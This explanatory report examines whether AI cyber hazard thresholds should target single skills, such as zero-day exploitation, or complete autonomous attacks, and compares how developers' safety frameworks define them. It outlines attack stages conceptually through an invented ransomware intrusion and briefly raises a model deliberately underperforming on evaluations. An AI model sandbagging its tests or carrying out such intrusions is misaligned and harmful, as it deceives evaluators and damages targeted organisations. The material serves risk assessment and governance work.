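# Single hacking skills or complete autonomous attacks: what should count as an AI cyber hazard

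## What is a cyber hazard trigger, and what can it be attached to?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for hacking ability. Some of these models can now find security flaws in widely used software, write programs that exploit the flaws, and work their way through simulated company networks. Because such abilities help defenders as well as attackers, developers and lawmakers have mostly set conditions in advance rather than trying to forbid the abilities outright. When a model meets one of these conditions, called a hazard trigger, the developer must add safeguards, restrict access or stop.

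People disagree about whether the condition should describe a single skill, such as finding previously unknown flaws, or a complete attack on an organisation, carried out with little or no human help. The choice affects which models count as dangerous, and how early.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code. An exploit is a program or a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should not allow, typically to run the attacker's own code. A proof of concept only triggers the flaw, often crashing the program, which shows that the bug is real and reachable. It does not show that an attacker could use the bug to do harm, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability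 to develop exploits*.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix, or patch, exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch available that many machines have not yet installed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways worse than zero-days, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it used.

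Definitions of "zero-day" vary. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. That definition excludes a flaw that a model finds in a laboratory and the maintainers then repair. Only a broader definition that doesn't require malicious exploitation works for testing models, because the tests have to happen before any attack.

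### One intrusion, stage by stage

Take an invented freight company with four hundred employees, and a criminal group that wants a ransom from it.

The group starts with reconnaissance. It collects staff names from public pages and scans the company's internet-facing machines, one of which is a file-transfer server that lacks a patch the vendor issued three weeks ago. This stage takes research skill, which means gathering scattered details and noticing the one that matters. The next step is initial access, which means getting into the network. Nobody has published an exploit for this flaw, so the group compares the patched and unpatched versions of the software and writes its own. That takes reverse engineering and exploit writing. If there had been no known flaw, the group would have needed to discover one or trick an employee into handing over a password.

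The exploit gives the group an account on the server with very few permissions. The group then uses a second flaw, this time in the operating system, to gain administrator's rights, a step called privilege escalation. This requires exploit writing again, though on a carelessly configured machine, being able to spot bad settings would be enough.

The server holds nothing worth a ransom. The group finds a saved administrator's password on it, logs in to another machine, maps the network, hits two dead ends, and eventually reaches the computer that manages every account in the company. This stage, called lateral movement, takes close to a system administrator's knowledge, plus the ability to keep track of a long job and recover from mistakes. For persistence, the group adds an inconspicuous account and a small program that reconnects automatically, so that it keeps its access after a reboot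 or a password change. It has to stay hidden, which requires knowing what the company's defensive tools look for. For its final aim, the group copies the customer contracts, encrypts the dispatch system and demands money. The coding at this stage is easy, but picking out the data that will hurt the company is harder.

Security specialists have several standard models of this sequence, or attack chain. The defence company Lockheed Martin's version has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". The ATT&CK catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, is more detailed, currently listing 15 tactics, with separate entries for stealing credentials, hiding, and disabling defences. Real intruders do not follow any of these models strictly; many, for example, set up lasting access before they move to other systems.

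The stages also differ greatly in the resources they take. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) call a stage that presents a significant hurdle a bottleneck. The team, at Google DeepMind, looked for bottlenecks using breach records and experts' estimates of the relative resources each stage takes. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is a steep drop in the resources needed for stages that used to take rare expertise or months of work. For N-day attacks, Xiao and colleagues identify exploit development as the stage where skilled people have historically been scarcest, though they note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources. If one stage holds most attackers back, there is a case for attaching the trigger to that stage alone. But testers may be looking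 at the wrong stage, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and covered reconnaissance, evasion and persistence much less.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

On the freight company's server, the group used one flaw to get in and another to become administrator. Those two flaws form an exploit chain, which is a set of vulnerabilities used together to take over one piece of software or one machine. The attack chain is the whole attack, from the first scan to the ransom note. An exploit chain can be extremely hard to build and still cover only a small part of the attack chain.

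Writers use "end-to-end" both for attacks on a single target and for attacks on a whole organisation. Cheng and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, credit its model Claude Mythos Preview with "complete end-to-end attack chains", but each test they report covers a single target, such as a browser component, an operating-system kernel or a smart contract. In one test, the model received 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It achieved the top result, which amounts to control of one browser tab, on 21 of them. Anthropic also described a browser exploit in which the model chained four vulnerabilities and broke out of two layers of containment. These are serious feats, but none of them is an attack on a whole organisation.

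*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) uses the phrase in its larger sense, for everything from reconnaissance to the attacker's objective. Britain's AI Security Institute tests something close to that in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main exercise is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. This one has 32 steps, ends in full takeover of a corporate network, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

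So "the model achieved an end-to-end attack" might refer to an attack on one browser tab or on a whole company. The research literature does not always make clear which is meant. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), for example, puts exploit chaining and the construction of attack paths under a single heading. This matters for a trigger because a developer who reads the phrase in the narrow sense will report a crossing long before one who reads it in the broad sense.

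### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the earliest from September 2023. The frameworks began as voluntary promises but now have some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to describe in it the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act back to the company frameworks.

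Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are written levels of ability that developers compare with test results. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes the trade-offs between these and other kinds of threshold. A threshold on computing power is the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A threshold on risk itself addresses the danger directly, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. A threshold on outcomes is based on how much the model would help cause a specific disaster, which requires a realistic scenario that is hard to write. Capability thresholds are a compromise between these options and are now the most common kind for cyber risk.

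A model that crosses a hazard trigger can still be released if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two decisions. The hazard trigger governs the first, which is whether the model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it could, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The usual safeguards are tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Nine of METR's twelve frameworks also include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Since a model can improve between tests, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" below the real one to give warning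 before a model reaches it.

The timing of the duty can vary with the level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule to Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring. OpenAI began acting on this possibility more than three weeks before its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical ability on 1 September.

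### The possible units

A trigger has to be attached to something testers can look for, and the smallest candidate is a single skill used in attacks, such as finding zero-days or writing exploits.

After a single skill, the next largest thing a trigger can be attached to is a set of skills. If "or" joins the skills, a model meets the condition by showing any one of them, which makes it an either-or trigger. If "and" joins them, the model must show them all, though not necessarily in the same attack. A model could therefore pass a separate test for each skill and still be unable to combine them.

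The larger units are whole operations. In an operation with human direction, a person chooses the target and decides what to do next while the model does the work. Without human direction, the person supplies a goal and then leaves the model to pursue it. The amount of direction can vary widely. A person who approves each command and a person who checks in twice a day are both directing the operation, in some sense.

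A trigger for any unit can also specify who benefits and what the target is. The Frontier Model Forum found that company thresholds cluster around two ideas, a fully autonomous attack and "non-expert uplift", meaning how much the model lets an unskilled person do. Many triggers refer to hardened targets, which are systems that are patched, well configured and protected by current defences, but the Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what good protection consists of. Two triggers that name the same unit can therefore set very different thresholds.

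The criminals in the freight company example could choose between two AI models. The bug-finding model reads the code of the file-transfer software, finds an unknown flaw, and has a reliable exploit by the afternoon. Once inside the network, it repeats scans it has already run, loses the password it found, and sets off an alarm. The network-roaming model has never discovered a flaw, but the company delays its patch for another two months, somebody publishes an exploit, and the model downloads it. It gets in, finds a badly configured service that grants it administrator rights, reuses a saved password, and encrypts the dispatch system by morning without help.

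| Trigger | Bug-finding model | Network-roaming model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits zero-days | Met | Not met |
| Zero-day discovery *and* lateral movement | Not met | Not met |
| Whole operation, person directing | Met, if the person can steer it through the network | Met |
| Whole operation, no person, any target | Not met | Met |
| Whole operation, no person, hardened target | Not met | Not met |
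| Zero-days *or* an unaided whole operation on any target | Met | Met |

The models are exaggerated, but the gap between breaking in and continuing an attack is real. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports tests of leading AI agents on a collection of 1,148 simulated networks, in which an attacker has to use each captured machine to reach the next. The agents were substantially better at the early break-ins than at continuing the attack. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI systems exploited real web vulnerabilities and disguised their attack code well enough to get past some defences. But they missed hidden entry points, struggled with long sequences of work after the break-in, and did much better on some runs than on others. This inconsistency creates a problem for whole-operation triggers, because if the condition is that a model "can" complete an attack, it is unclear whether three successes in ten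 are enough.

### Firing too early and firing too late

A trigger fires too early when it imposes safeguards on a model that would not have enabled serious harm. The developer is the first to bear the burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a two-week pause in one kind of training, an indefinite hold on the largest planned run of that kind, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Not all of this burden resulted from a threshold, since OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

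Restrictions can also hurt defenders. The freight company's security contractor could have used the bug-finding model to find and fix the same flaw, but restrictions that keep criminals away from the model may keep the contractor away too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening systems before strong attacking ability becomes widely available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to such models, but the argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's word, since flaws stay open while an unnecessary restriction delays defenders.

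A trigger fires too late when a model does serious damage before meeting the condition. That damage falls mainly on people who had no part in writing the trigger, such as the freight company and its customers. Xiao and colleagues expect owners of slow-to-patch equipment, including industrial control systems and medical devices, to be especially exposed. A developer that writes its own trigger is therefore harmed directly if the trigger fires too early, but bears only a fraction of the harm if it fires too late.

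*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that a threshold that depends on automation could be triggered too late, because AI might enormously strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The post still rates the stakes of cyber misuse as relatively low for models that customers can reach only through the developer's own servers, because small abuses would probably come to light before large ones, and the developer could then withdraw the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer do this.

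## When is one hacking skill dangerous without the others?

How much a model helps a human attacker depends on which skills the attacker lacks. A gang that already knows how to steal passwords and encrypt servers gains little from a model that does those things well, but may gain a lot from one that writes exploits. This is the theoretical case for attaching a hazard trigger to a single skill when people can supply the rest of the attack.

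### When people do the rest

Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 100 person-days. One model cuts the time needed to write exploits to a tenth but doesn't help with anything else. A second model does the same for every other part of the attack but doesn't help with exploits.

| Stage | No AI | Cheap exploits only | Everything else cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Writing the exploit | 60 | 6 | 60 |
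| Moving through the network | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Keeping access | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Final aim | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total person-days | 100 | 46 | 64 |

The model with one skill saves the team 54 days, while the model with four skills saves only 36. If a stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and a model makes it k times faster, the total time falls to (1 − f) + f/k of what it was. Even a model that wrote exploits instantly would leave the team with 40 days of other work, and the longest remaining task would be moving through the network. At that point, a developer that still tested only for exploit writing would be testing a stage that no longer slows attackers down.

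Person-days also don't measure how scarce a skill is, which affects how much a model helps a particular attacker. The table's figures are for a team that can do all five stages if it has the time. A gang with no exploit writer can't finish the attack in any number of days, so the exploit-writing model makes an impossible attack feasible. But if somebody already sells a working exploit for a few hundred dollars, attackers can buy it instead of spending 60 days writing one, and the model adds almost nothing.

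### Which stages are expensive in real attacks?

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried in 2025 to work out this kind of cost table for real attacks. They started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. The attempts included looking up known flaws, polishing fraudulent emails and automating the theft of data from hacked Gmail accounts. The team combined these with breach records and picked seven attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting). They compare the set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, because the aim is to keep estimating the costs of the same attack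 types as models improve.

To find the expensive phases of an attack, the team asked ten offensive-security experts from Google to assess thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI, and how much the equipment would cost. The team priced labour at $500,000 a year and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

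Weaponization, which roughly means building the malicious code before delivering it, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Pursuing the final aim accounted for about 18%, or 11% without SolarWinds, an outlier. No other phase averaged as much as 10%. Costs were spread more evenly across phases in the major data breaches than in the other attacks.

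With these averages in the formula, a model that eliminated the cost of weaponization would cut the total cost of an attack by about a third, much less than in the illustration. That supports a single-skill trigger less than one might expect. But the survey estimated how long the work would take an imagined Google security expert, who already has the rare skills, so it probably understates how much a model would help people who lack them.

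The team then collected 50 challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. They came from a private library, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. In each, the model has to hack a small system to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 30 commands per attempt, solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at writing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea.

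Those scores are out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview was chaining browser flaws a year later. The method is still useful because it gives a reason to consider which challenges a model solves as well as how many. Eleven solved challenges in exploit writing would have been much more worrying than eleven in covering tracks. The framework's last step is to estimate from such results how much cheaper a model makes each type of attack, but the published results include only solve rates and a heat map of potential savings. They therefore don't establish how worrying a given score is.

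### An attack with one dominant bottleneck

Computer worms are probably the best case for a single-skill trigger. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and destructive worms wipe or encrypt data as they spread. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to building one is obtaining an "elite exploit". An elite exploit needs no action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control of a remote machine, and works on very widely used software.

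Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is the leak of EternalBlue, an exploit that analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year on. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within two months, North Korean hackers had used it in WannaCry and Russian hackers had used it in NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. These are the only major worm attacks in their data since 2009, and both came soon after the exploit became freely available.

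A worm has a short attack chain, so an attacker needs few skills beyond writing the exploit. An exploit that spreads by itself replaces the lateral movement an intruder would do by hand, and the attacker can now buy the component that encrypts or wipes the data for around $1,000.

Still, the remaining work was not trivial. Amateur hackers vastly outnumber state teams, and some would surely have liked to release something like WannaCry, but none managed it before most systems had the patch. WannaCry's own code was full of mistakes. NotPetya got in through Ukrainian accounting software that the attackers had compromised, and used a freely available password-stealing tool to reach machines that EternalBlue couldn't. So an elite exploit may not be enough for a weak attacker. Halstead and Righetti reply that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at writing the rest of the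 worm too, since both depend on general coding ability. If they are right, the single skill is useful as a trigger partly because it is a sign of the others.

In a survey conducted mostly in 2025, about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters considered a scenario in which a freely downloadable model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit in three months. The scenario did not require a model that could run an attack by itself, but the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 still roughly tripled, and expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold. The sample is small and the respondents disagreed a lot, especially about how willing states would be to launch such attacks.

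### When nobody does the rest

If no person is helping, the attack ends at the first step the model can't do. The chance of completing the whole attack is then the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

A model's chance of completing an attack is the product of its success rates at each step, so small failure rates matter a lot in a long attack. The corporate network range described earlier has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time completes it about 19% of the time. To complete 60% of attacks, a model needs a success rate of about 98.4% per step. A modest gain in reliability across all the steps can thus turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Perfecting a single step does much less. Raising one of the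 32 from 90% to 100% moves the total from 3.4% to 3.8%. The exception is a step the model is very bad at. If a model succeeds at four stages 95% of the time and at a fifth 5% of the time, it completes 4% of attacks. Raising the fifth stage to 95% increases that to 77%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in general. If a long task consists of equal steps with a constant, independent chance of failure, success falls exponentially with length and every agent has a half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the risk of failure instead tends to decline as a task goes on, but questions it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk within each task were constant, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations.

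Multiplying the success rates of the steps can understate a hacker's chances, because attackers can often retry. If each step works 90% of the time and a failed attempt has no consequences, one retry per step raises each step's success rate to 99% and the 32-step attack's to 72%. Attackers can also retry with a new victim. A gang that has a 3% chance against each company and doesn't care which one it hits has about a 95% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries. Defenders limit these retries, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm that ends the attack or warns other companies.

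Attackers also often have more than one way through a stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats initial access as succeeding if either phishing or exploiting a vulnerability works. If each has an independent 60% chance of working, the attacker gets in 84% of the time.

Failures also tend to occur together, which is the biggest problem with the calculation. Suppose a model succeeds at every step on nine networks out of ten and fails at every step on the tenth. Testing each step separately would give a 90% success rate, the same as before, but the model would complete 90% of whole attacks instead of 3%. On the tenth network, retrying would not help, however many times the model tried.

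In practice, a model's failures tend to cluster around one cause. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four fairly old or small models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The models fully exploited it in 25 to 85 of their 100 runs, and the main cause of failure differed between models. All 39 of the Claude model's failures happened because the service hosting it truncated its responses, while 52 of a small Qwen model's 75 failures happened because it declared the job finished too early. One repair to the surrounding software might remove most failures of this kind at once, so it makes little sense to treat them as independent chance failures at separate steps.

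### Putting numbers on harm

Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, worked with Quarks and colleagues to build nine models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). They had looked at DeepMind's seven attack types and found that some, such as phishing, were only one step of an attack, so they wrote fuller scenarios.

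Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step, with the steps taken from MITRE's catalogue. Where an attacker has several techniques for one step, the model allows for cases where any working technique is enough and cases where the attacker must choose one without knowing whether it will work.

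To estimate the effect of AI, the team used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Experts considered the hardest task a model could solve and estimated how access to such a model would change each number. Nine human experts did this for ransomware attacks on small firms, and a language model playing five invented experts did it for the other eight scenarios.

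With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Overall, AI helped most with initial access, running malicious code on the victim's machines, and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios. None of the four main factors contributed most in every scenario. Sometimes AI made attacks more likely to succeed, and sometimes it mainly brought in more attackers or raised the damage. If this is right, no single stage can represent the danger of every kind of attack.

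Reconnaissance, the second most expensive phase in DeepMind's survey, barely figures in these results. This is partly because Murray and colleagues often set its success rate to 100%, reasoning that there would be no attack to model without it. To save effort, they also asked for no new estimates for steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. A stage can be slow and expensive without often failing, which makes it a bottleneck in terms of cost but not success rate. Anyone who wants to attach a trigger to "the bottleneck" therefore has to specify which kind they mean.

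The numbers are unreliable, and the team advises against basing decisions on them. In the one scenario with both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. In two scenarios AI seemed to reduce the harm, which the team attributes partly to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty.

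Anterola and colleagues reused part of this work and found that multiplying the step estimates from the ransomware scenario gives an 8.4% chance of completing an attack. In a more recent evaluation than the one described earlier, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts. The researchers leave the sevenfold gap between these figures as an open question. Part of the gap exists because the range gives the attacker a fixed way in, and dropping the 60% estimate for initial access raises the product to about 14%. The range also has no defenders, whereas real firms usually have some. But the gap is a good reason not to predict the success of whole attacks from separate estimates for each stage.

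They estimate that making a Mythos-level model publicly available without special safeguards would cause about $68 billion a year in extra harm, before counting any benefit to defenders. Around $50 billion of that would come from high-volume crime such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Intrusions into larger companies, where the ability to complete a whole attack matters most, would account for $18 billion. Zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations would add only about $60 million.

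Low-skill crime dominates Anterola and colleagues' estimate because of a modelling choice, as they say plainly, so the estimate doesn't show that both candidate triggers are aimed at the smaller part of the problem. They chose the split between types of crime so that it would add up to a global total of $500 billion, and they assumed that AI-assisted newcomers would succeed in only 1% of zero-day attacks on hardened organisations. Halstead and Righetti modelled a worm instead and got billions of dollars of harm from one exploit-writing skill. Most of the disagreement about which skill drives harm comes from the choice of attack to model.

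### From a test score to a claim about risk

A developer still has to decide what a test result means for a particular model. It can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for hacking, based on the claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

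The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In its example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks proxy tasks, smaller tasks that should predict success at the full attack. The example uses one set of puzzles on discovering vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them, with pass marks that correspond to what a "cybersecurity apprentice" could do. If the non-expert can't reach that level with the model's help, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest attacks, because a model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

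This argument is that a model is safe if it fails a component task, which follows only if attackers need that skill and can't get it elsewhere. A single-skill hazard trigger counts a model as dangerous if it succeeds at the task, so it depends on a different assumption, that someone or something will supply the other stages of the attack.

The two invented models in the freight company example show that tests of vulnerability discovery can understate or overstate danger. The network-roaming model fails every such test, so a developer that relied on them would call it safe, though it needs only a public exploit to do its damage. The bug-finding model passes them easily but is harmless when its user can't guide it through a network. EternalBlue is a real example of both cases. After it leaked, attackers no longer needed the skill to write the exploit, but most people who could download it still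 couldn't build an attack like WannaCry.

Goemans and colleagues list further ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Scores on separate tasks may miss what happens when skills combine. A developer keen to release a model has a motive to choose tasks the model does badly at. Testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability, while attackers build better tools around it or, if they work for a state, train it further on a private collection of vulnerabilities. A model might also underperform on purpose, though they thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Conservative pass marks and outside review of the tasks would help with some of these problems, but not with kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. For those, the template relies on watching for new attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary, but a model with downloadable weights can't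 be withdrawn.

A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. Neither of the benchmarks in SaferAI's models tests social engineering (tricking people), although several of the scenarios depend on it. In the forum discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a contributor to the project says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the project's main limitation, and that experts sometimes saw little connection between the task they were shown and the attack step they had to estimate.

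Proxy tests also become less useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues left Cybench out of their calculations because leading models already solve about 93% of it. When a model passes nearly all of a test, its developer can no longer cite failures as evidence that the model can't carry out a complete attack, but still doesn't know whether it can combine the skills into one.

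## Which unit do company frameworks, laws and standards use?

Most large developers have avoided choosing between the two units. The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds of six companies as they stood in January 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft count a model as dangerous if it can either perform a single skill or carry out something close to a whole attack. Amazon's threshold covers only finding and exploiting flaws, and Google DeepMind's doesn't specify a unit. Anthropic now judges its models by a threshold based on a whole operation, from a separate document it wrote to comply with California law.

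### OpenAI's either-or triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it applied version 2 to Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still working on written rules for training runs.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition names two ways to do this. A model can run whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or it can automate both the discovery of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and their exploitation. A model that could only find and exploit such vulnerabilities automatically would therefore be High, even if it could not carry out an attack from start to finish.

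The word "including" introduces the two ways, so there may be others. A model that made it very easy to trick employees out of their passwords would also remove a bottleneck, so it would arguably count as High. The definition of High doesn't mention zero-days. A published flaw that thousands of companies haven't patched is certainly operationally relevant, so automating N-day attacks might be enough, at least if working out which flaws a target has counts as "discovery".

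Both conditions are harder to meet at the Critical level, though meeting either one is again enough. Under the skill condition, a model with tools must develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Under the operation condition, it must devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

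OpenAI gives different reasons for the two levels. At High, it worries that automation could multiply existing kinds of attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At Critical, it worries about a new kind of threat, such as one person hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It considers novel operations the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce, which explains why "novel" appears only at the Critical level. The skill condition doesn't fully match this reasoning, because it requires exploits for only "many" systems, while OpenAI describes the danger of exploits for "all software". OpenAI may have deliberately set the threshold below the ability it fears, or it may have worded the explanation loosely.

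OpenAI also covers the ability to complete an attack alone outside its cyber category, in its research categories, which are abilities it is studying but has not yet given thresholds. One of these is Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including tricking people where necessary. For a model that is High or Critical in any tracked area, OpenAI's listed response to this ability is a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. A model can be High for hacking without any long-range autonomy, because the skill condition doesn't require it.

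OpenAI uses a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording almost exactly, and Tier 2 repeats High but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The examples next to Tier 2 are more demanding than its description, because they combine technical novelty, goal-directed campaigns and consistent performance. If they were requirements, Tier 2 would be close to a whole-operation trigger. Since OpenAI labels them as examples, the either-or reading is probably right. When it published the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it defines the most serious risks.

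### Anthropic's complete and autonomous operation

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be. The compliance framework contains the tiers for hacking, which Anthropic (2026) restated in June in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use, and Mythos is provided without them to selected partners.

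A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with active operations that use known techniques. It may automate some of the work but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence".

Tier 2 is much narrower than OpenAI's triggers because a model must meet all of its conditions. Neither of the two hypothetical models that the criminals considered using against the freight company would reach it. The network-roaming model can complete the attack alone but doesn't develop anything new. The bug-finding model develops new exploits but can't get through a network. Someone who used both together could probably ransack a fully patched company, even though each model would still be in Tier 1.

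"Adaptive persistence" has at least two possible meanings. As a stage of an attack, it would involve finding new footholds as defenders remove the old ones. In ordinary English, it means continuing to try after something fails. A range with no active defenders can test only the second, because no one is trying to remove the model's access.

The tiers also leave a gap. Tier 1 describes known techniques used with human help, and Tier 2 describes new techniques used without it. A model that finds unknown flaws and writes new exploits for a skilled human team fits neither description, and Anthropic's own exploit tests measure a similar ability. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, so it evidently treats Tier 1 as covering everything short of Tier 2.

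The Responsible Scaling Policy used to be worded very differently. The version that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026 described the capability as being able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic gave three alternative examples: zero-day exploit chains, complex malware, or large intrusions that are hard to detect. "Enhance" on its own would cover a model that made human attackers much more effective without completing anything itself.

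The safeguards on Fable 5 are also closer to the older text than to Tier 2. Until it can limit access to people it trusts, Anthropic expects to block actions including exploit development, credential theft, privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence, which are all component skills. One reason to block individual skills is that a filter has to act before it is clear whether a complete attack will follow. But Anthropic's written threshold for whole operations did not require these blocks, since Fable 5 is a Tier 1 model. Anthropic chose to block these skills because it judged the test results strong enough to justify doing so.

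### Google DeepMind's move from autonomy to uplift

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reached the enablement level if it let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. The autonomy level required a complete attack, but only on an easy target, so the network-roaming model would have met it by attacking the freight company.

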